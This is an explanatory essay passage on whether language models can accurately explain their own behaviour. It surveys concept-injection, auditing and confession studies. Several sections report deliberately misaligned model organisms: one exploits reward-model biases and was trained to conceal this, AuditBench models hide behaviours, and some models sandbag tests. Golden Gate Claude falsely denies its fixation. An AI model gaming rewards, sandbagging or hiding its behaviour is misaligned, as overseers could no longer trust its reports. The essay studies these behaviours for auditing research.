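Text in the context can also change a model's report even when what the report is supposed to describe has not changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a system that rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. With every action, the models had to rate their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and returning them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

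After models used this tool, their distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although they were no closer to finishing the task. Szeider compared this with runs in which the tool claimed only to check the system's status. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the supposed reset and not at all after the status check. GPT-5.1's ratings fell by 0.38 and 0.08, a difference small enough to be chance, so the claim that all four models failed the test is weaker for GPT-5.1. In another version, pairing the soothing description with a neutral message produced about the same drop as the full treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still showed the effect when told to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task.

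Szeider acknowledges that the tool may have worked like a placebo. Its description might have changed something inside the models, and the ratings might have reflected that change accurately. Even then, the ratings would be useless as evidence about the task.

This experiment tested reports of a current state, not of causes, so it is only indirect evidence about a chatbot that explains a digression. But if a sentence about a tool can change a self-report this much, an article that attributes Grok's digressions to a glitch could plausibly do the same to Grok's explanation of them.

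### "I was weighted too heavily on this topic"

Grok told one user that it digressed because of an "over-weighted subset of training data". This sounds technical, but it only means that the topic was weighted too heavily, and it's hard to say what would make that false.

"Weighted" could mean that the training data contained too many documents about South Africa, that a reward signal favoured replies mentioning it, or that the numbers inside the model somehow made the subject more likely to come up. In the loosest sense, any chatbot that raises a subject too often has given it too much weight. The sentence then only repeats the user's complaint, and it would be true whether the cause was a bad system prompt or bad training.

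The sentence doesn't identify any data, such as a set of documents, or when they entered training. It also doesn't specify a comparison for "too heavily", which might mean compared with an earlier version of the model, with other topics, or with what the company intended. Each would require a different measurement. Finally, the sentence contains no prediction that a test could contradict. Someone who seriously proposed training as the cause could predict that the topic would keep appearing after the operator restored the old prompt, and that a version of the model from before the suspect training would not raise it. If either prediction failed, that would be evidence against the theory.

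Grok, which can inspect neither its weights nor its training set, was also in no position to know.

What a listener should learn from the sentence depends on how much more often the model would produce it if it were true than if it were false. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that training or a prompt caused the digression. Suppose also that the chatbot would blame its weighting 30% of the time if training was the cause and 25% of the time if a prompt was. Then:

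P(training | sentence) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.55

The explanation moved the listener from 50% to about 55%. A listener who began at 20%, perhaps because the digressions started and stopped within a day, would end at about 23%. Confident wording makes no difference unless the chatbot is more confident when it is right, and Grok's answers gave little sign of that.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help much. With these rates, a listener would need around 470 independent answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1, because a chatbot that gives its weighting as the reason 30% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that does so 25% of the time. The listener would also have to know both rates, and nobody does. Ten answers from the same chatbot that all cite the training data may show only that it usually gives this explanation.

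The same explanation would have been roughly right about ChatGPT's goblins and, if xAI's account is accurate, wrong about Grok's digressions. A chatbot that gave it in both cases would have been right once without having any information about either.

### When an explanation is worth more

A chatbot's explanation can be much stronger evidence when the chatbot can read the cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it would quote a particular instruction 60% of the time when that instruction is in its context, and produce the same wording only 1% of the time when it isn't. A quotation would then raise a listener's confidence that the instruction is there from 50% to about 98%. If posts quoting the supposed instruction had spread online and the chatbot could search them, it might produce the wording 30% of the time without having the instruction in its context. The same quotation would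 then raise the listener's confidence only to about 67%.

The Einstein experiment offers some support for the idea that a model can more easily report a cause it can read. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues moved the inserted sentence from the reasoning trace to the user's message, and the model correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. When the sentence was in the trace, the model had treated it as its own decision and given an unrelated explanation. So having the text in the context isn't enough, and it also seems to matter whether the model treats the text as someone's instruction.

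The best evidence in favour of self-explanations also comes from causes that a model can read. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease. They then changed one or two details and asked a second model to predict the first one's new answer, with and without its explanation of the old one. They measured the benefit as:

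gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the second model's accuracy from 70% to 79% (invented numbers), the gain would be 30%, because they would eliminate 30% of its errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations did contain information about how the models made decisions.

Most of that information didn't require special access, though. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families lost even less, so an outsider could supply at least 88% of the benefit. The remainder suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but it's a modest basis for trusting a chatbot's account over anyone else's.

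Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Training can bring explanations closer to behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of its earlier behaviour to predict how its answer would change without a cue. When its current behaviour differed from those examples, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in three kinds of task. But the cues were again text in the input. A model that can predict how a hint affects its answer may still be unable to identify which reward led it to mention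 goblins.

An explanation can be useful even when it proves little, because it may suggest what to test. ChatGPT attributed the "Half Moon Bay" sign in Willison's picture to something he had said before. He could test this by removing the stored memory of it and asking for the picture again. If the sign kept appearing at the same rate, the explanation would be wrong. A user who is told that some training data was over-weighted can't run a similar test, because they can't remove the data.

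## Can a model notice a topic placed in its internal activity?

Steering adds no text to the context, so a model that could detect a planted topic before writing about it would need some access to its own activations. Its explanations of its own behavior could then, in principle, draw on those activations as well as the text.

### Golden Gate Claude

Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024, came out of research on breaking a model's activations down into recognizable concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, took activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and trained a much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild them from a large stock of "features". Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that the autoencoder can add in a larger or smaller amount:

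activations ≈ baseline + (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

The training penalized the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations badly and for using many features at once. The largest version had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

The features came without labels, so the researchers worked out what each one meant from the text that activated it. One responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. To check that this feature influenced what the model wrote, they held its strength at ten times its usual maximum. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the model then began to identify itself as the bridge.

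Anthropic reports that when asked for a love story, the public version wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and the reason it gave was the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

One user, riceissa (2024), asked the model about its fixation and published the conversation as *golden gate claude, round 1*. The model began by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it replied, "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge." It added that its first response had not mentioned the bridge, and that it had later decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco. After losing several rounds of a game that required it to avoid the subject, it said it couldn't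 resist because the bridge was "an amazing sight that demands attention".

The transcript alone refutes the denial. The later admission described the behaviour accurately, but it came after the user had pointed the behaviour out. It also attributed the behaviour to the bridge's beauty, when the model actually mentioned the bridge because Anthropic had amplified a feature inside it. This is only one conversation with an old model, and the amplified feature was distorting everything the model wrote, including its explanations.

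Even a correct answer would have proved little. By then the context was full of mentions of bridges, and a model can infer that it has a fixation by reading its own replies, without any access to its activations. A better test has to get the model's answer before the planted topic appears in the text.

### Concept injection, step by step

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, designed such a test at Anthropic and ran it on the company's own models. It begins by finding a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept such as dust. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words:

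dust vector = activations for "dust" − average activations for other words

This removes whatever the requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to dust. The next step is to tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and to ask whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model reads the question and writes its answer, software adds the vector to the activations at one layer:

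new activations = old activations + (injection strength × dust vector)

In control runs, the model gets the same question with nothing injected. A run with an injection counts as a success only if the model answers coherently, affirms that there is an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the thought correctly. The order matters most, because if the model wrote "dust" first, it could infer the injection from that odd word in its own answer.

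With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 concepts. In 100 control runs, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect anything. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but a "yes" is fairly good evidence of an injection under these conditions. If the model says yes to 20% of injections and there was a 50% chance of one, a "no" lowers that chance only to about 44%, so it is very weak evidence that nothing was injected.

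Success depended heavily on the layer where Lindsey injected the concept, and peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey used a later layer, the model sometimes noticed the concept only after it had started to talk about it. For example, when the concept was "amphitheaters", the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

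Detection also depended on the strength of the injection, and worked best in a narrow middle range. A weak injection usually produced a denial. With "ocean", the response was that the model detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. A strong injection made the answer about the injected concept, as in Golden Gate Claude. With "vegetables", the response was that fruits and vegetables were good for the model. Some concepts went undetected at strengths that were sufficient for others.

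To test whether injecting anything simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yeses did not rise. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because the vector pushed it to talk about dust and the claim was the easiest way to do so. In a variant of the prompt, the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

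The result depended heavily on telling the model about injections in advance. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the concept. Even in successful runs, the experiment can confirm only that there was an injection and what it was about. It can't confirm the rest of the answer, where Opus 4.1 might call a thought "overly intense" or say that it stood out unnaturally.

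### Making a model accept a word it never chose

Chat software can prefill a reply, which means writing part of it for the model. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange but added the "bread" vector to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled word. This time the model often answered that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting a different word's vector didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" vector after the prefilled answer. The visible text was identical in each case, so the model's answer depended partly on the stored activations from before the word appeared, as though it were checking whether it had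 planned to say the word.

This is better evidence of access to past activations than anything in the Golden Gate conversation, but it also shows how such access can mislead. The model's earlier activations did contain "bread", but only because Lindsey had put it there, and the model mistook it for its own intention. It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it, and in another it was plausible enough for the model to assert confidently.

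### What counts as privileged access

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can learn that fact in a way that outsiders can't. Lindsey requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to change when that state changes. The state's influence on the report must not pass through text the model has already written. A model that correctly describes itself as a language model, because its training taught it to, does not meet these conditions.

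Lindsey's last requirement is that the model must represent the fact that it has a thought, not merely express the thought. If someone injects "love" and asks a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then finish with the word its activations make most likely. It can do this without recognizing that it has the thought. Asking whether a thought was injected is a harder test, because the vector for "love" doesn't contain the answer "yes". Lindsey concedes that passing this test is only indirect evidence of the required representation, and that the experiments didn't find the representation itself.

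Song and colleagues, whose definition Lindsey discusses, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with no more computation. This would rule out a model reading its own transcript, since anyone can read a transcript. The standard is sensible for a user who wants to know whether asking the chatbot is better than asking someone else.

### Does the model know what it noticed?

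Several research groups followed up Lindsey's experiment in 2026, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) summarizes their main objections. Models detect that something has happened far more reliably than they identify what it was, and in yes-or-no tests the intervention itself can make a model more likely to answer yes. Singh and colleagues add that models can't reliably distinguish interference with their activations from manipulation of their input, so they may only be detecting that something doesn't fit.

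Lindsey's data partly address the objection that the model was guessing. Opus 4.1 could have named any word, so it would rarely have named "dust" by luck, and its 20% success rate includes only runs in which it named the right concept. But the vector itself makes the model more likely to write about dust, so once the model has answered yes, ordinary steering may supply the right word. Lindsey accepts this and regards the initial detection as the part that needs explaining.

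Results with random vectors, which don't represent any known concept, support the same conclusion. At a higher strength, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice something in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it gave followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. The simplest explanation for these results is that some mechanism detects activations that don't suit the context, and the injected concept then influences the sentence the model writes.

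Two results count against the most skeptical version of this account. One of the follow-up studies that Ferrara cites removed the injected signal before asking for a report, and the effect remained, so the signal can't merely have been steering the answer as the model wrote it. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could name the concept injected over a sentence and, when asked to repeat the sentence, copy it word for word, so they hadn't simply mistaken the injection for text. But following two different instructions correctly is easier than identifying the kind of interference, so this doesn't fully answer Singh and colleagues.

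### Tests on public models

The sceptics' best evidence is Ferrara's own experiment. He tested eight models with public weights, from seven families. His software altered one part of the model's computation in some runs and nothing in matching "sham" runs, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen altered run would get a stronger report of change than a sham run, with ties counting as half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5.

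The models' activations did contain the information, however. A linear probe (a simple classifier applied directly to the activations) told altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it gave lower confidence in that answer when something had changed, with a score of 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words the model produces.

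Defenders of introspection can reply that these models were small. The largest had 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and in Lindsey's experiments the most capable models did best. Ferrara leaves the question open for larger models. His controls for general disruption were incomplete in most of the models, but this hardly matters for a negative result, because those controls are meant to rule out other explanations for a success. More importantly, outsiders can't repeat the injection experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. So the strongest positive evidence comes from the company that makes the model, and the independent evidence is limited to much weaker models.

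Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Lindsey also tested base models, which had not yet been trained to be chatbots, and none of them noticed a planted topic more often than it falsely reported one. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that ordinary training never shows a model its own internal states, so it has little chance to learn to describe them. His main example is models that divide their work among many sub-networks, called "experts". Without special training, such a model can't report which of 256 experts ranked highest for the word "cat" at a particular layer, although an engineer can easily check this inside the model. Geiping found that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that an ability to notice steering can emerge from general training on which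 replies people prefer.

A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a physical difference between reports that depend on that state and reports that don't. They trained a model to choose products for fictional characters with random hidden preferences, then asked it in a separate conversation to state those preferences as numbers. Early in training, the model chose well, but the correlation between its choices and its descriptions of them was only about 0.25. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to give reports.

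They then measured how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting, in 32 pairs of models. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. So the accurate reports probably drew on the same stored preferences as the choices. This is some of the best evidence that a self-report can be caused by what it describes, but it concerns preferences learned over thousands of training steps, not a planted thought that lasts only a few sentences.

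### Which internal states can become words

Anthropic's later work suggests why a model might report some of its activations and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final activations, at that token and later ones:

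J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Applying J to the activations at a given moment, followed by the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because a pattern may lead to a word in one unusual context without being generally available for the model to talk about.

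When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, it wrote only the count. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be built from a few such word patterns. J-space holds only a small part of what the model represents. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who questioned Anthropic's team while the work was in progress, locate J-space in a band of intermediate layers in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

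Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts don't depend on it. If that is right, the model can't readily describe much of the processing that makes one word more likely than another. This would be consistent with Claude's mistaken account of how it adds numbers.

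In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, so it would miss a phrase like "white genocide", although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. It also finds concepts the model is ready to mention without showing why the model would mention them. For example, the lens might show "goblin" shortly before a goblin appears in the response, but not what put it there.

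### Why an ordinary digression is harder to explain

Suppose a chatbot could report its activations perfectly and said that the concept of South Africa had been strongly active before it answered a question about baseball. A line in the system prompt, a search result, a habit from training or an engineer steering the model could have activated that concept. The report would be true in every case, so it would not show which one was the cause.

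An internal mechanism for detecting unusual activations wouldn't help much either. It could detect steering because the planted concept doesn't fit the text. But if a system prompt tells the model to discuss South Africa, activations about South Africa do fit the text, and the model's best evidence of why it raised the topic is the instruction itself. If training has made a model prone to mentioning goblins, goblin activations are normal for that model, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. The "bread" experiment suggests that the model might even report, with apparent sincerity, that it had meant to mention them.

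Users also ask in worse conditions than Lindsey did. They usually ask after the reply is finished, sometimes in a new conversation, and they don't first explain concept injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 the open question about anything unusual, its answer was yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. If a user thought there was a 1% chance that the operator was steering the model, a "yes" to that question should raise the estimate to about 2%.

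## Can a model report what its training taught it?

A concept that researchers inject into a model's activations disappears when they stop injecting it. A habit learned in training is stored in the weights and can affect every reply, so a model might be better able to describe it. If chatbots could describe such habits reliably, it would be worth asking them about a strange one even when nothing in the context explains it.

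### Tendencies that the training data never named

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can sometimes describe a tendency it learned from examples, even though the examples never name it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues used the same three experimental settings with public models. They fine-tuned one model to gamble, for example by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. They fine-tuned another to write code with security holes and a third to play a game. In the game, the model had to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing what it was doing.

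Each model then answered questions about itself, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" All of the gambling model's answers fit its training, as did 85% of the insecure-code model's. In the word game, 66% of answers fit the training when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

The questions gave the model a lot of help. One named both possible answers, and another listed ten words and asked which one the model was trying to get the user to say. An open question about unusual habits gives the model much less help.

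The ability may also be simpler than it sounds. Bozoukov and colleagues got almost the same self-descriptions by adding a single fixed vector to the activations of a model without the fine-tuning. So training may give the model a constant push toward risk, which makes it choose gambles and also makes it more likely to say "risk" when someone asks about its preferences. Its answer would then be accurate even though it had not examined how it makes choices. The researchers also did not find a general capacity for self-description. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and when the researchers swapped them, only 10% to 22% of answers were right.

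A model's self-ratings can also change when its behaviour does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse this (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, 2026). The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first step than they did originally or after the second. Such ratings could be a useful warning, but they don't identify the data responsible.

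### A model that put chocolate in recipes

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that, unlike the models above, was trained to hide its tendencies. It was a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding flaws. The model exploited mistakes in reward models, the programs that score replies during reinforcement learning. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate made no sense, because its training had taught it that reward models favour recipes with chocolate.

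In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model organism from Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta, in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. Next, they generated several replies to each of many prompts, counted how many of the biases each reply exploited, and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring replies over the lowest-scoring ones. They left a few biases out of this stage, and the model began to exploit those more often too, so it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. Finally, an automated interrogator tried to get the model to confess, and the researchers trained it to favour replies that kept the secret.

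Before the last stage of training, the model could explain its behavior surprisingly well. In one conversation, it gave a probability as both a percentage and odds, and ended an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. When the user asked why, the model cited biases in the reward models used in its training. It added that reward models heavily penalize replies that admit this.

After the last stage, the model answered the same question by calling the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful" and defending the documentaries as valuable suggestions. The researchers had largely scripted this response. To produce examples of concealment, they had told the model to pretend that any quirk was "purely for benign purposes". The model's confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the secret.

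The model that gave the earlier, franker answers had read documents describing both its habits and their supposed cause, and it cited an Oxford study that appeared in them. Its answers therefore don't show that a model can work out where its habits came from. ChatGPT presumably had nothing similar to read about its goblins until OpenAI investigated them.

Even with those documents, the model could attribute a habit to the wrong cause. The researchers had it complete a sentence about the "root cause" of an assistant's inappropriate use of chocolate. Before concealment training, its continuation mentioned reward models but attributed the chocolate to their supposed penalty for admitting flaws, rather than their supposed preference for chocolate recipes. After concealment training, it wrote that the assistant was trying to satisfy users.

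### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench*, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and compared ways of uncovering them. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and becoming increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models readily reported their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Even after that, the models trained on documents reported it more readily than those trained on demonstrations. As with the chocolate model, it apparently helps if the training data describes the behaviour.

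In each test, an auditing program run by Claude Haiku 4.5 questions one of the models, sometimes with an extra tool, and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The test counts as a success if another model judges any guess to be right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of tests. Since the models rarely disclosed their hidden behaviours, it did best with those it could see in their replies, such as flattery.

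### An add-on that makes models describe themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to describe their own habits. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. One kind of copy refers to tidal pools in any context, a clear example of raising a topic nobody asked about. Another introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling.

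They then trained one add-on, called an introspection adapter, to work with all the copies. An adapter is a relatively small set of changes to a model's weights, so the combination is:

self-describing copy = original model + changes that taught this copy its habit + adapter

Only the adapter changes during this training. The software attaches it to one copy after another and asks general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. It then adjusts the adapter to make the correct description more likely. The same adapter has to produce "tidal pools" with one copy and "spelling errors" with another, so it has to use whatever differs between the copies and can't succeed by memorizing one answer. A last round of training favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

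Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench's models, which differed in behaviour and training from their own copies. An auditor using it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The lead may be smaller, because *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for a tool that has the model complete many fragments of plain text. These rates are for an auditor with ten guesses, so a person who asks one question shouldn't expect a correct answer 59% of the time.

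Without an auditor, the adapter got 50 of the 56 models to describe their hidden behaviour correctly in at least one answer. The grading was fairly loose. For example, a model that secretly withheld information that might help someone harm animals got credit for claiming to mention animal welfare in every discussion.

Much of the knowledge the adapter uses seems to be in the models already. In tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, an adapter made of one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct self-descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out existing knowledge rather than teaching a new skill. They don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

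### Sixteen habits and no aim

Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on the rebuilt chocolate model, asking it 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the researchers had left out of the reward stage, so the adapter can reveal habits that nobody directly rewarded. The count doesn't include any behaviours the model falsely reported.

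None of the 100 answers mentioned the aim that the model's separate habits had in common, which was to get high scores from reward models. This doesn't prove that the model couldn't report this aim, because the adapter had learned from copies with one main behaviour each, and the correct answers in its training described what each copy did, not why. But even a long list of accurate reports can leave out what an investigator most wants to know.

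The adapter was also worse at revealing behaviours that the model already had before the adapter was trained. Researchers normally train the adapter on copies of an ordinary model, then apply it to a version that has since learned something new. For two of AuditBench's behaviours, Shenoy and colleagues instead started with a model that already had the behaviour and trained the adapter on copies of that model. Only 8% and 10% of answers then revealed the behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% in the usual order and 0% without an adapter.

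The drop matters for commercial chatbots because someone who asks ChatGPT about goblins wants to know about a habit of the current model, not how it differs from an earlier one. A company that had kept a version from before the habit appeared could train an adapter on it, but the adapter might work less well after a lot of further training.

Adapters also produce reports of habits the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the original model, which had no added behaviour, many of the reports described habits from the adapter's own training set. The researchers describe the false-positive rate as high.

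They also tested an adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. For these models, 33.0% of the adapter's answers described some kind of sandbagging, against 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such answer should raise the estimate only to about 19%. The details were usually wrong. The answers tended to say that the model would answer certain questions incorrectly "unless a password is included", which was how sandbagging worked in the adapter's training set but not in these two models.

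### A successor that invents less

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including one with no hidden behaviour. The results were erratic. The adapter always detected a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, but never detected one that answered entirely in French after a code word. When the researchers taught the first habit again with different training settings, detection fell from 100% to 10%. Where the adapter missed a habit completely, nearly every answer confidently described another habit that the model didn't have.

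Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model under investigation, using the data that gave the model its habit. They first find a vector for the behaviour, much as Lindsey found one for dust, by comparing the model's activations on that data with its activations on ordinary prompts. They then train the adapter to activate this vector while the model answers questions about itself. This alone can make a model perform the habit, for example by answering in French, so another part of the training keeps the answer in ordinary English, with the aim of getting the model to say that it speaks French.

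The researchers asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers named the right behaviour. The new method averaged a hit rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. This measure is generous, because a model that gave the right answer only 20% of the time would score a hit on 67% of questions if its five answers were independent. The share of all answers that described an invented behaviour fell from 59% to 29%, which is a real improvement but still high.

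An adapter trained on the data that taught the habit could just be summarizing that data. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied their method to saved versions of the French-answering model from different points in its training. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report when the model had barely learned the habit, and more than 50% did once it had mostly learned it. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports depended at least partly on what the model had learned.

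Some reports described behavior broader than the examples in the training data. One model was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions. With the new adapter, it often wrote that it tended to say untrue things in general, which was correct. The researchers' automated judge probably overcounted such reports, since independent raters agreed with only about 30% of those it classified as general.

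Even when models reported their behaviour correctly, they often gave the wrong trigger. A model might state accurately that it switches to French, but claim that it does so "when the user greets me in Spanish", when the real trigger was the code word. Kutsyk and Zieliński found this error often with both adapters, but their scores don't reflect it because they measure only whether the reported behaviour is right.

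The new method requires the training data behind the habit, so only someone who has that data and already suspects it can use the method. All of the test models learned their habits by imitating examples. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for habits learned from rewards in reinforcement learning, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was.

### Training a model to confess

The adapters help someone investigate a model from outside. OpenAI has also tried training a model to report its own failures as part of normal use. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a second text, a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about.

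A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the main answer's score, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting that it broke a rule. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure in 25% of the training.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It then wrote in its confession that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

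OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, and reports that the average probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, not of the failures:

share of failures hidden = (share of cases with a hidden failure) / (share of cases with any failure)

If the model had failed in 20% of cases (an invented figure), 4.4% would mean that it hid 22% of its failures. If it had failed in half, it would have hidden about 9%. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in some of the hacking tests, the model confessed nearly 90% of the times it broke the rules, which leaves a little over 10% unconfessed.

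OpenAI also ran an experiment in which a weak model scored both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to fool the weak one with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all its failures. OpenAI explains this by saying that a truthful account is usually easier to write than an invented one that will satisfy a judge. This seems plausible when the evidence is in the conversation, as with a miscounted sentence. It's less convincing when a model explains where a habit came from, because the judge can't check that any better than the model can.

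In a confession, a model reports whether its answer followed its instructions. If Grok had been able to write one, it might have noted that a paragraph about South Africa had nothing to do with a baseball player's statistics. If the order to discuss South Africa was in its context, Grok might also have listed that order as an instruction it had followed, which would have exposed the cause. But a habit that came from training leaves no instruction to list, so a model confessing to an unwanted goblin could at best report that nobody had asked for one.

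### Naming a habit and naming its cause

These experiments give more reason to trust a model's description of what it tends to do than its explanation of why. The gambling models could report their preference for risk, and adapters got many models to describe habits they had been trained to hide. But models with these adapters often reported made-up triggers, and the chocolate model never stated the aim behind its habits. None of the methods was meant to identify which examples or which reward had created a habit.

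The difference probably arises because the model still has the habit, so the activations that produce it can also influence the model's description of it. The history of the habit may leave no separate trace. "I often mention tidal pools" would be an accurate report whether the habit came from examples that people wrote, examples that another model wrote, or a reward signal.

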